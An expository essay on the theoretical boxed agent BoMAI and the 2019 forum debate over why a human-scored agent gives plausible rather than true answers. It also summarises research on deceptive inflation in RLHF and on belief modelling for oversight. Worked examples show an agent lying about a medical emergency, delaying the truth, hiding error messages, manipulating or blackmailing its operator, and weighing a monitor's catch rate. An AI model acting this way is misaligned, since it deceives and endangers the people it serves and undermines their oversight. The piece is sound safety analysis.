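# Why a question-answering agent scored by a human may give plausible rather than true answers

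## The sealed room, the operator and the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from a score. The agent takes an action, receives some information about the result and a number called the reward, and then acts again. Nobody tells it which action was correct. Over many rounds it learns which actions tend to bring high rewards, and a reward-maximising agent picks whichever action it expects to bring the largest total reward. The designer can base the reward on almost anything, such as points in a video game, the distance a robot walks, or a person's opinion of an answer.

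A person scoring answers can judge them only by what they believe. A false answer that sounds right therefore scores as well as a true one that sounds right, and better than a true one that sounds wrong. An agent built to maximise the score has no incentive to give true answers except where the person can tell them from false ones.

The problem shows up clearly in Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, a theoretical agent that converses with one person in a sealed room. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) presents BoMAI as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that a generally intelligent agent will by default seek power, including power over people, because power helps with nearly any goal. Cohen posted a first version, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical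 discussion of AI safety. The objections relevant here came from the comments under that post.

BoMAI is a theoretical agent. To choose its actions, it would have to compare every possible plan for an episode, using a model of the world picked from an infinite list of programs. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". They defend their work by pointing to game-playing, where the theory of exhaustive look-ahead came long before any program that could play well.

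### One door

BoMAI runs on a computer with no connection to the outside, in a room that holds one person, the operator. At each time step, BoMAI puts text on a screen. The operator reads it, then types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning terms, the text on the screen is the action and the typed reply is the observation. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, *m*, and a time limit ensures that no episode goes on forever.

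The room has one door, which the operator opens by pressing a button. If the operator presses it with *j* steps left in the episode, BoMAI receives a reward of 0 and an empty string of text as its observation for each of those *j* steps. This completes the episode, and only then does the door open. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

BoMAI adds up its rewards one episode at a time. At the start of an episode it searches for the policy, meaning a complete plan of what to put on the screen in every circumstance, that gives the highest expected value of this sum:

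*V* = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₘ₋₁

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step and rₘ₋₁ the reward at the last. The sum excludes later rewards because the agent is "myopic", meaning that it chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode. If the operator leaves after *k* steps, every later term is 0 and the sum shrinks to r₀ + … + rₖ₋₁. For example, if an episode has ten steps and the operator gives 0.8 at each, the full episode is worth 8 to BoMAI. If the operator leaves after the third step, the episode is worth 2.4, and rewards in later episodes do not make up the difference.

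Cohen left the engineering of the room out of the paper but sketched it in the forum discussion. The operator sits in a glass box. A vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, a second vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals). The operator types by interrupting laser beams with a hand, and blocks one particular beam to end the episode and open the doors. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the machine erases its memory and explosives destroy the installation. One participant called this thorough but still would not have trusted it to contain a superintelligent machine, which might know physics that its builders do not. Another remark in the same exchange was that the box need not be perfect as long as the agent finds it easier to manipulate the person inside than to get out.

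The room is meant to make events outside it useless to the agent. Suppose BoMAI persuaded the operator to go out and build a device that would come back and type in a reward of 1 at every step. This would be an excellent plan for an agent that maximised reward over an unlimited future. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical model of general intelligence, would eventually seek arbitrary power in order to take control of its own reward. BoMAI would gain nothing from the plan, because the operator cannot act outside without opening the door, which ends the episode, and by then every reward that BoMAI counts has already been recorded. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious, meaning that it has no reason to seek power or effects outside the room.

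### The two theorems

Cohen and colleagues prove one result about ability and one about safety.

The result about ability relies on a human mentor. BoMAI has to learn how its surroundings work, so in some episodes the mentor chooses the actions in its place. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, capped at 1, and falls towards zero as experience accumulates. When a commenter asked why a human should do the exploring, Cohen answered that an agent driven by its own curiosity would have to try even killing everyone, in case that turned out to be a cheat code for reward. With the mentor in place, BoMAI in the limit collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. If the mentor is an honest expert whose answers earn 0.7 a step on average, BoMAI will eventually earn about 0.7 or more. The theorem covers only total reward, so it doesn't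 establish whether BoMAI earns it with the mentor's answers, with better ones, or with false ones that please the operator more.

The safety result has to deal with a loophole. BoMAI plans using a world-model, which describes how actions lead to observations and rewards. At the start of each episode, it adopts the world-model that is most probable given its past experience and starting assumptions. One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, while another treats it as the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. Both fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that plans with the memory-cell model has a motive to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that will later alter the cell, and the door doesn't protect against this.

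Cohen and colleagues respond by penalizing world-models for using memory. Each model has a limit, ℓ, on the number of working-memory cells it may use during an episode, but no limit between episodes. Its prior weight, or credibility before any evidence, is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = ½, each additional cell halves the weight, so twenty more cells cut it by a factor of about a million. A room's contents have a limited number of possible configurations, so a model of the room alone should need only modest memory. A model that also tracks the effects of the agent's actions outside the room during the episode should need more.

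That last "should" is the main assumption of the proof. Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate world-model in which an episode's rewards depend on outside consequences of that episode's actions takes more memory than the true model. They also assume that the true model is somewhere on BoMAI's list and that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. Under these assumptions, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only world-models without such dependence from some episode onwards approaches 1. The empirical support for the memory assumption is slight. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, memory use grew with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it does not test the specific comparison the proof needs.

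The phrase "from some episode onwards" also doesn't specify when that episode comes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented at length under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, thought safety in the limit was easier to get than Cohen made it sound, because the argument assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong before the limit arrives. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal answer for the early period. They expect the agent to learn soon that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor's episodes could teach this to the agent well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans for it. They hold that this belief is enough to make the agent unambitious. The belief also gives the agent a reason to keep the door shut, a consequence they do not draw out.

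Both theorems concern reward and what the agent has reason to affect, not whether its answers are true, so an agent that told its operator pleasant falsehoods could satisfy them completely. In a short section on whether BoMAI would do the tasks people set it, Cohen and colleagues write that it has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and that the reward favours correctness only so far as the operator can recognise it. They regard this kind of deception as a fault one can tinker with, since an unambitious agent does not cause a catastrophe just by misleading its operator.

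The same section discusses blackmail. BoMAI might threaten damage outside the room unless it gets high rewards, and it would have no reason to call the damage off because it is indifferent to what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the threat would be credible, because the agent could carry it out only through the operator, who could defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing.

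### The objection of 2019

Cohen published the forum post in early 2019, while the paper was under submission to a conference, and asked for criticism before putting the paper anywhere people could cite it. He offered $15 a comment, up to a total of $365, and opened separate threads for each assumption, for the box and for general concerns. The prizes he eventually listed add up to $365, including $145 for Christiano and $180 for Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography.

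Dai's opening comment in the thread for general concerns made four numbered points. The first was the question about human exploration. The second was an objection to the word "benign", which Cohen was using for an agent without goals outside the room. Dai pointed out that such an agent would still hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. Third, he argued that the system could answer only questions whose answers the operator could evaluate correctly within a single episode, and that it would answer any others with whatever sounded best. His fourth point was an example in which the operator asks about symptoms and the true answer would send the operator out for emergency treatment, so the agent would get no more reward that episode. Dai said this was "maybe not a big deal", but offered it as a counterexample to the draft's claim that even an omniscient agent would "continue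 to accomplish whatever task we wanted".

Cohen conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" in that sentence. He said the tasks had to be ones that an operator could convert into a reward without leaving the room. That included giving an answer that sounds plausible to the operator, but not giving the true answer to a difficult question. He thought this restriction covered the symptoms example too.

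Christiano also made Dai's third point, but as an objection about usefulness. He argued that the system would supply "answers that look good to a human" when its owner needed answers that were good. In a complicated world where other people had less restricted AI advisers, someone who relied on it would quickly fall behind. Cohen gave the point its own thread and a $20 prize. He again replied there that if an agent has no outside ambitions, people can safely adjust it until its plausible answers come to resemble good ones. He noted that he and Dai had never quite agreed about this.

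Cohen and Dai disagreed mainly over how far an agent could manipulate the operator's mind. Cohen suggested dividing the room in half, with a second operator who watches the first for signs of hypnosis and can only end the episode. Dai worried less about hypnosis than about an agent that persuades the operator to adopt a worldview in which it deserves high scores, or that gives a series of seemingly deep answers which the operator later wants to spread. He put the probability above 0.9 that something like this would be the best way to maximise reward, provided that the episodes and answers were long enough. Cohen replied that nothing in the design selects for effects outside the room, so a catastrophe there would be a surprising accident. That is a fair reply to the fear of catastrophe, but it gives no reason to trust the agent's answers.

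The criticism led Cohen to revise the paper. The revision of 30 May 2019 replaced "benign" in the title with "unambitious", a word that had come up in the exchange with Dai. Cohen explained that the title included "asymptotically" because he had proved the result only in the limit, though he suspected that it held for the agent's whole lifetime. He also changed the prior after Christiano showed that the original one behaved very strangely at any finite time. The version published by the AAAI conference in 2020 used another prior, the one that penalizes memory use. This version dropped two of the earlier assumptions and no longer needed the "amnesia antechamber", a chamber for inducing memory loss in the operator. It kept the operator's typed reward and the rule for early exit, on which Dai's objection rests. Its discussion of task completion covers deception and blackmail but not the case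 in which a true answer would make the operator leave the room. An extended journal version followed in 2021.

Dai's comment contains two separate difficulties, which Cohen's reply treats as one. The first is judge error. A judge is any person or system whose verdict on an answer becomes the reward, and judge error is the gap between the score the judge gives and the score the answer would get if its truth were known. Where the gap is wide, as it may be for a research proposal that nobody can check from inside a room, the agent does best by sounding right. The second is that a true answer may end the episode. Even if the operator believes the answer at once and gives it full marks, the agent loses every remaining reward, because acting on the answer means opening the door. A more expert operator would reduce judge error but would not change the loss from an early exit. Letting the rewards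 continue after the door opens would remove that loss, but it would also restore the motive for meddling outside that the rule exists to take away, and the judge would be as fallible as before.

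## A research proposal the operator cannot check

When Dai asked what questions anyone would put to BoMAI, Cohen said he would send an eminent cancer researcher into the room to ask for a research proposal. The researcher would then go out and test it. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen acknowledged that the proposal might be worthless, no matter how plausible it seemed.

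Cohen and colleagues speculate that if the operator typed in enough relevant data about cancer, BoMAI would learn an accurate model of the disease, including the likely effects of various treatments. It could then propose groundbreaking research even if its human mentor was not particularly good at the subject. But BoMAI receives its reward before the operator leaves the room, and therefore before any experiment. Until then, the operator can read the proposal, ask questions about it and compare it with what they already know, but they cannot find out whether the treatment works.

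### How the agent chooses

Suppose that the agent has two proposals to choose from and one step left in the episode. The researcher will type 1 if they accept the proposal and 0 if they don't. One proposal describes a treatment that works, but by a mechanism the researcher thinks unlikely, so the agent predicts a 70% chance that they will accept it. The other describes a treatment that doesn't work but fits the prevailing theory, and its chance is 80%. The expected rewards are:

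- true proposal: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- false proposal: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The agent presents the false proposal, and would do so no matter how small the difference. It may know which treatment works, but this knowledge affects its choice only by helping it predict the researcher's reaction.

This can happen even if the researcher is a good judge. They might accept only 5% of false proposals picked at random. But if the agent can choose among 1,000 false proposals, and one of them has an 80% chance of being accepted, the low average doesn't protect the researcher, because the agent will look for that one.

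A slightly larger model shows how the loss depends on the quality of the judge. Each candidate proposal has a correctness *C*, measured on a scale where 0 is average, and the judge gives it a score *S*:

*S* = *C* + *E*

Suppose correctness *C* and judge error *E* are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The judge's errors are then typically twice as large as the real differences between proposals. Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. Correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance. Because both distributions are normal, a proposal with score *s* therefore has an expected correctness of *s*/5.

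The agent now generates 1,000 candidates and presents the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.24 × 2.24 = 7.25. A fifth of this, 1.45, is correctness, and the remaining 5.80 is judge error. A perfect judge would give the highest score to the most correct proposal, which would have an expected correctness of 3.24.

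The general formula is *M*/√(1 + σ²), where *M* is the expected highest value among the candidates under a perfect judge and σ is the standard deviation of the judge error. It gives these values for the expected correctness of the winning proposal:

| Number of candidates | Perfect judge | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.29 | 1.45 |
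| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 3.44 | 2.17 |

In this model, a bad judge still selects partly for truth. Even with σ = 2, searching through more candidates finds better proposals, though the error in the winning score grows four times as fast as the correctness. An operator who understood the model could divide each score by 5 to estimate the proposal's worth accurately. This would save them from disappointment but would not get them a better proposal, because the ranking would stay the same.

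These results depend on two assumptions that are doubtful for an agent that plans. One is that judge error is independent of correctness. A false proposal may be easier to oversell because it can fit whatever the researcher already believes, whereas a true one has to fit the facts, including inconvenient ones. If so, correctness and judge error are negatively correlated. With the standard deviations used here, choosing the best-scoring proposal no longer improves expected correctness once the correlation reaches −0.5. At −0.6, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected correctness of −0.40, which is worse than that of a proposal picked at random, and searching more candidates lowers it further.

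The model also assumes that very large errors almost never occur. A real person may have blind spots, such as a type of statistical argument they never check or a tendency to favor work that confirms their own. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 benefits from a blind spot and gains 20 points regardless of its correctness. About ten of 10,000 candidates will get this bonus, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. Its expected correctness is roughly 0.7, compared with 1.72 in the same search without the blind spot.

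BoMAI predicts the operator's response to every text it could put on the screen, so if its model of the operator was good enough, it would find the operator's largest blind spots without relying on chance. Its reward is also capped at 1 per step, so once it has an answer that is certain to get full marks, making that answer more correct would not increase its reward.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

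So far the judge error has been a number added to the score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives it from what the evaluator believes. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, a program infers from their choices how much they value each outcome, and the system is then trained to produce outcomes with high inferred value. Earlier theory assumed that the people could see everything the system did. On that assumption, enough comparisons reveal the value of every outcome up to an additive constant, which suffices to identify the best policy.

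Lang and colleagues drop the assumption. In their model, the system goes through a sequence of states *s*, but the evaluator receives only observations *o*. From these the evaluator forms a belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*), which assigns a probability to each sequence *s*′ that might have occurred. They then judge the output by its expected value under this belief. If *G*(*s*) is the true value of a sequence, and each sequence always produces the same observations *o*(*s*), RLHF learns this value instead:

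*G*ₒᵦₛ(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′), summed over all sequences *s*′

With unlimited data, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one with the highest average *G*ₒᵦₛ, which means the one whose outputs look best to the evaluator.

Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error message doesn't know whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. Suppose, for illustration, that an untouched computer is worth 0 to the user and a failed installation −5, and that a user who sees no error message thinks there is a 90% chance the computer is untouched. A failure with a visible error message scores −5. The same failure with the message hidden scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the assistant learns to hide it. A more suspicious user, who thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant is hiding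 a failure, would give the same result −4.5. Hiding the message would then gain the assistant only 0.5, but an assistant that had left the computer alone would also score −4.5.

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways a score can be wrong. The overestimation error is the amount by which *G*ₒᵦₛ exceeds *G*, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*ₒᵦₛ, or 0 if it doesn't. Judge error is the overestimation error minus the underestimation error.

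Their central theorem compares the policy that RLHF prefers with the policy that is truly best. If the two differ in true value, the preferred policy is worse but looks at least as good, so the judge's average error in its favor must be larger. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, where the system appears to perform better than it does. They call the second overjustification, where the system gives up some real value to make a good impression. In one of their examples of overjustification, the assistant clutters its output with overly detailed logs. In the cancer example, leaving a known toxic effect out of a proposal would be deceptive inflation, and choosing a weaker treatment because its rationale is easier to defend would be overjustification.

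The theorem assumes that the probability of an evaluator choosing one output over another depends smoothly on the difference in their believed value. Lang and colleagues say this is false of real people, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. They also find that the gap between apparent and true value would close if an evaluator knew the system's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects. Such an evaluator would give correct scores on average even without observing anything. They call this case unrealistic, and the cancer researcher is far from it, since someone who could predict the effects of every proposal would not need BoMAI.

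If designers knew what the evaluator believed, they might be able to work back from mistaken scores to the evaluator's real values. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers those values up to an additive constant. In other realistic cases, several sets of values fit all the feedback equally well, and a system that acts on the wrong set can do arbitrarily badly. They also found in proof-of-concept experiments that accounting for the evaluator's limited view can improve performance.

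Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend this approach to evaluators who see everything but do not understand it. For example, someone may see every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and still be unable to tell how far it is correct. The cancer researcher is in the same position. Lang and Forré also consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to entire sequences of events, so they suppose that people think in terms of features, such as "correct" or "safe". The true value of an output is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person's score uses the same weights, but for the features the person believes are present.

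Designers can learn from a mistaken score if they know what the evaluator believed. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A program that treats this reward as correct learns to put the hand in front of the ball. If the designers know the evaluators thought they saw a grasp, they can treat the same reward as evidence that the evaluators value grasping.

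The method needs feedback on proposals that the researcher believes vary enough in their features. If the researcher thinks every proposal they see is both novel and sound, and gives each one 10 points, the designers can infer only that novelty and soundness are worth 10 together. If the researcher also gives 3 points to a proposal they consider novel but unsound, the designers can infer that novelty is worth 3 and soundness 7. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity about the person's values remains. They prove that a model is complete if the person's beliefs about the observations span all the combinations of features that can occur.

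Nobody can write down a real person's features and beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can replace the exact one if it is complete and can represent everything the person's features can express. They suggest building such a model from large AI models, whose internal representations may contain the relevant human concepts. The idea is preliminary and theoretical, and the paper has no experiment to support it. Using it would also require a change to BoMAI, which currently maximises the number the operator types, not an estimate of what the operator would have typed if they had understood the research proposal.

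### Testing the proposal and coming back

Cohen did not claim that BoMAI's first proposal would be any good. He expected no catastrophe from a bad one, so he was content for the researcher to test it, learn from its failure and return to BoMAI. He thought a correct idea would probably appear after enough repetitions, because the agent would have to convince an increasingly well-trained evaluator.

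Cohen and colleagues describe a fuller version of this protocol. After people find a fault in a solution that had seemed convincing, a team of operators with a better understanding of the problem goes in to evaluate a new proposal. In the next episode, they ask BoMAI for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. If that argument convinces them, they should be better at judging the proposal that follows.

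In the model with 1,000 candidates, learning reduces σ, the standard deviation of the researcher's errors. If experience halves σ from 2 to 1, the expected correctness of the winning proposal rises from 1.45 to 2.29. Halving σ again gives 2.90, compared with 3.24 for a perfect judge. In the example with two proposals, the agent would offer the true one, with no change to its design, if the researcher became suspicious enough to lower the false one's chance of acceptance from 80% to below 70%.

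How much the researcher learns depends on the test. An experiment on cells may give a clear answer in a few weeks, while a trial that measures how long patients survive can take years. Some proposals fail because the experiment was badly done, which may teach the researcher the wrong lesson. BoMAI also learns between episodes by updating its world-model with everything the operator types, including reactions to earlier proposals. It therefore gets better at predicting what will convince the operator as the operator gets better at judging.

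Cohen and Dai disagreed about which kind of learning would matter more. Cohen expected that an operator who heard many arguments would become noticeably better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning. Correct reasoning would then become a good way for BoMAI to seem convincing. Dai thought the operator might instead have many weaknesses, which the agent would exploit one after another. He didn't know how to settle the question without a superintelligent AI to test. The disagreement matters because, in the blind-spot example, experience that removes ordinary errors but leaves a few very large ones would do little to improve the winning proposal.

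Cohen and colleagues include a human in the room because nobody knows how to write a program that can score a good argument or a promising research agenda. They do not consider the human a safety measure. For some tasks, an automatic test could take the operator's place. Cohen's example was protein design, where a machine would read BoMAI's text as a sequence of amino acids, synthesise the protein, measure some feature of its behaviour and set the reward accordingly. He added that this would require rechecking whether the box was really sealed.

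A machine of this kind has no beliefs for the agent to exploit, but it can still make errors. If it measures only how strongly a protein binds to a tumour cell, it will score a protein just as highly when it also binds to healthy cells. The agent then has reason to find the protein with the best measurement, which may not be the best medicine. An automatic test is therefore most useful when it measures something close to what people want, and no such test exists for a complete cancer research programme.

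### Asking the agent for criticism

Cohen also said he would ask BoMAI how to make a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions, then ask in the next episode why that design would fail. That way, the operators would not have to build something dangerous to find out whether it worked.

Dai replied that two episodes would not be enough. BoMAI chooses its criticism, like its proposals, to get a high score. A convincing criticism might be false, so the operators would need another episode to ask what was wrong with it, and another to check that answer. If they eventually decided that an argument was bad, they would have to ask for a replacement and start again from there. Dai described this as searching an exponentially large tree of arguments by hand.

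The number of arguments grows quickly. If every claim has three possible counter-arguments, and the operators follow them to a depth of six levels, the tree contains:

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 claims

At one hour per claim, this would take about 27 working weeks of 40 hours, and a seventh level would add another 2,187 claims. If the operators misjudge only 5% of the claims on the bottom level, they will get about 36 wrong. The agent benefits from finding the arguments that the operators are most likely to misjudge, so these mistakes would not be spread at random.

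The operators would not always have to examine the whole tree, because a single sound objection defeats a claim and they can stop once they find one. If they were perfectly lucky in which objections they followed, they could confirm a true claim at the top after examining 79 of the 1,093. But they don't know in advance which objections are sound, and even the smaller number grows exponentially with the tree's depth. Cohen conceded that the search was exponential, though he wasn't sure in what. He suggested it might be the number of concepts people have names for. Dai pointed out that debate, in which two agents argue against each other before a judge, was meant to make the AI do this searching.

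### Winning the operator over

Cohen's protocol assumes that the researcher leaves the room with a proposal to test and with their judgment unchanged. This assumption fails if Dai was right that the agent would do best by winning the operator over. A researcher who had come to admire the agent might explain away a failed experiment, or not run it at all, and would return as a worse judge.

Another commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that a sufficiently powerful agent would manipulate the operator whenever it expected less than the maximum reward for honest work. It would therefore never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen accepted the reasoning, but expected manipulation to be quite hard compared with other tasks. If it turned out to be easy, people could change the setup until it was hard. For instance, the second person watching the operator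 could set all the episode's rewards to 0 at any sign of trouble.

Even an imperfect monitor could make a difference. If honest work earns the agent 70% of the maximum reward and manipulation has a 90% chance of earning all of it, the agent will manipulate. If the monitor would catch one attempt in four, the expected reward for manipulation falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is less than the 0.7 for honest work. This works for manipulation that looks suspicious, but it would be less useful against a persuasive, mistaken lecture on cancer biology, which might also convince the monitor.

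The commenter also saw a danger in making the operator harder to influence. He or she thought BoMAI is safe mainly because manipulating the operator is the easiest way for it to get full marks. If that became harder, the agent would have more reason to look for another way, such as interfering with the electrical hardware. Cohen disagreed, saying that the system is safe because the agent has no goals outside the room as long as the box is secure. If the box were not secure, he said, he would agree with the commenter's conclusion.

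Dai had a further objection to fixing these problems one at a time. Some ways of manipulating a person might lead to a global catastrophe, even though the agent didn't intend it. Operators who blocked each method and tried again would run this risk repeatedly, rather than once if they gave up on the design after the first case of manipulation. If one method in twenty were catastrophic, the risk would be 5% after one case and about 40% after ten. Dai also suggested limiting the number and length of answers in an episode as a partial remedy. This would leave less room for persuasion, but also for a detailed research proposal.

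Cohen was not persuaded by the argument about repetition. He thought that even an operator who became devoted to BoMAI would probably lack the skills to take over the world, and that the agent would have no reason to teach them. Dai explained that he meant instead an operator who spreads bad but extremely persuasive ideas that permanently limit what humanity can achieve. Cohen suggested that history might show how likely this was. He gave Christianity as an example of an influential set of ideas that, in his opinion, had neither spread virulently enough nor been harmful enough to qualify. But history is a weak guide here, because no past idea came from a system that could search every possible text for the one most likely to win a person over.

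### Falling behind better-advised rivals

Plausible answers can also put users at a disadvantage even when they do no direct harm. The model gives an idea of how far BoMAI's users might fall behind, as Christiano predicted. From the same 1,000 candidates, a user whose judge error has a standard deviation of 2 gets an answer with an expected correctness of 1.45. A rival who has reduced that standard deviation to 0.5, perhaps by letting the system learn from real results, gets 2.90. The rival has this advantage in every decision they ask about.

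Christiano also doubted that BoMAI would be worth the computation it requires. The number of plans it searches doubles with each unit of episode length. He was willing to bet that an equally large group of people would do better, since they could carry out the same search or think of something smarter. He also asked why BoMAI's owners, if it had an accurate model of physics as the theory allows, wouldn't use that model to simulate a person and give them a long time to think. He thought this would be safer and more useful.

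Cohen replied that the agent would surpass human performance long before its model of the world was perfect, because people manage with very rough models of each other. A practical version would replace the exhaustive search with a method that samples promising plans. Since BoMAI is basically an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unusual prior, he saw no reason it couldn't become highly competitive. Even if he is right, making the agent faster and better at earning reward doesn't help the operator recognise a true answer.

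Cohen mentioned two changes to how BoMAI is rewarded, both meant to improve its answers. One adds a second agent with opposed rewards. The other, an earlier idea of his, involves scoring predictions after the episode.

A different commenter thought that owners would not put up with the restrictions for long. In the commenter's example, advice to build wind farms might look good to the operator but later turn out to kill birds and increase pests. A system that kept running could correct its advice, but BoMAI's episode would already be over, so its owners would have a strong incentive to remove the safety measures and let it operate continuously in the outside world. Cohen answered that people who believed the measures were preventing human extinction would keep them, and that BoMAI did not add to whatever pressure already existed to run a dangerous AI. The commenter replied that the pressure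 comes from other operators, for example in a rivalry between China and the United States. Cohen said that dealing with this pressure would need treaties as well as technical proposals, and that people could work on the two separately.

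## A medical emergency where the true answer ends the episode

In Dai's medical example, the operator asks BoMAI, "Given these symptoms, do I need emergency medical treatment?" The correct answer is yes, but Dai predicted that BoMAI would say "no" to keep the operator in the room, since leaving would end the episode. Unlike the cancer researcher, this operator may easily recognise the true answer, but BoMAI would still get less reward by giving it.

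### What each reply is worth

Dai gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose ten steps remain, including the one in which the agent replies. The operator gives 0.8 for an ordinary satisfactory step. A true "yes" earns 1, but there is a 95% chance that the operator then leaves. If the agent says "no", the operator believes it with probability *q* and carries on with other questions for the rest of the episode. Otherwise they see through it, type 0 and leave. The expected rewards are:

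- true "yes" at once: 1 + 0.05 × 9 × 0.8 = 1.36
- false "no": *q* × 10 × 0.8 = 8*q*

The false answer has a higher expected reward than the true one once *q* exceeds 1.36/8, or 0.17. The agent would therefore lie even if it expected the operator to catch the lie four times out of five.

The threshold depends on how much of the episode is left:

| Steps left, including this one | True "yes" at once | False "no", if believed | Lying pays if *q* exceeds |
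|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | (never pays) |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 8.00 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 4.96 | 80.00 | 0.06 |

The agent's incentive to lie also depends on how seriously the operator takes medical advice. If a true "yes" made them leave only half the time, it would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 7.2 = 4.6, and a lie would need a 57.5% chance of success to match it. If they never left, the truth would be worth 8.2, more than any lie. So the agent has the most reason to mislead an operator who would act on its answer.

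The agent could also keep the operator in the room without an outright "no", by saying that the symptoms need attention but that there is time to finish the session. If this answer scored 0.9 and made the operator leave only 10% of the time, its expected value would be 0.9 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.38.

### Asking questions until the last step

Dai's example leaves out something better for the agent than any of these. It can ask where the pain is, when it started and whether it has happened before. A doctor would ask the same things, so the operator may well give each question the usual 0.8. At the tenth step the agent says "yes". By then the operator's departure costs it nothing, and the total is:

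9 × 0.8 + 1 = 8.2

Each question the agent asks before telling the truth adds 0.8 to its total and removes 0.04, the value of the step the operator might have stayed for anyway. One question raises the plan's value from 1.36 to 2.12, and nine raise it to 8.2. That is more than the agent would get from a false "no", which earns 8 even if the operator is certain to believe it.

In this example, "no" is the best reply only if the agent has to answer at once. Otherwise the agent tells the truth, but as late as possible. If each step takes two minutes, the operator hears about the emergency 18 minutes later than they could have. In the case of a stroke, that delay might matter as much as a lie.

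Real operators would not wait patiently for nine questions. Suppose they have a 10% chance of giving up and going to a doctor after each one. The agent then expects about 4.90 from the questions and 0.39 from the final "yes", for a total of 5.29. It would expect more from a false "no" that settled the matter for the rest of the episode if the operator had more than a 66% chance of believing it.

An operator who dislikes evasive answers could give each question only 0.1. Nine questions and a "yes" would then earn 1.9, and the agent would gain by lying whenever *q* exceeded about 0.24. An operator who is strict about delay but not good at spotting lies therefore makes the agent more likely to lie.

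### Whether a better judge would solve the problem

Cohen thought he had already ruled out Dai's example by restricting BoMAI to tasks that an operator can convert into a reward without leaving the room. His reply is reasonable as a limit on what he was claiming for BoMAI, since an operator who needs a hospital test to learn whether they are ill cannot check the answer from inside the room.

But an operator who remembers enough first aid to recognise that "yes" is correct can type 1 before pressing the button. The task then meets Cohen's condition, yet the agent still has a reason to avoid the true answer.

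The table below varies the judge and the episode length separately to show the effect of each. It also includes a healthy operator who asks the same question. An honest "no" to this operator earns 0.8, like any ordinary step, while a false "yes" earns 1 if the operator believes it. We assume the operator believes a false alarm more than 80% of the time, so on the final step a false alarm has a higher expected score than an honest answer.

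| | Operator is ill | Operator is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Fallible judge, ten steps | Delayed "yes", or a false "no" if delay earns too little | False alarm at the last step |
| Judge who spots every falsehood, ten steps | Delayed "yes" | Honest "no" |
| Fallible judge, one step | "Yes" at once, if the operator would believe it | False alarm |
| Judge who spots every falsehood, one step | "Yes" at once | Honest "no" |

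A judge who spots every falsehood removes the false "no" and the false alarm. The agent can still delay by asking about the pain, because a question is not false. To remove the incentive to delay, the operator would have to score each question below 0.04. Someone who already knew this was an emergency would score questions that low, but they would not need to ask the agent.

In a one-step episode, the agent has no way to delay its answer and loses no later rewards by ending the episode. But the operator's judgment is no better. If a frightened operator accepted a true "yes" only half the time and a reassuring "no" nine times out of ten, the expected rewards would be 0.5 for "yes" and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "no", so the agent would reassure them. Getting an honest answer at once in every case requires both a one-step episode and better judgment from the operator, so the operator's limits as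 a judge explain only part of Dai's example.

### The belief that keeps the agent in the room

Cohen and colleagues rely on BoMAI learning early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, because this belief keeps it unambitious. In the symptoms example, the same belief leads BoMAI to expect less reward from the true answer, which would end the episode.

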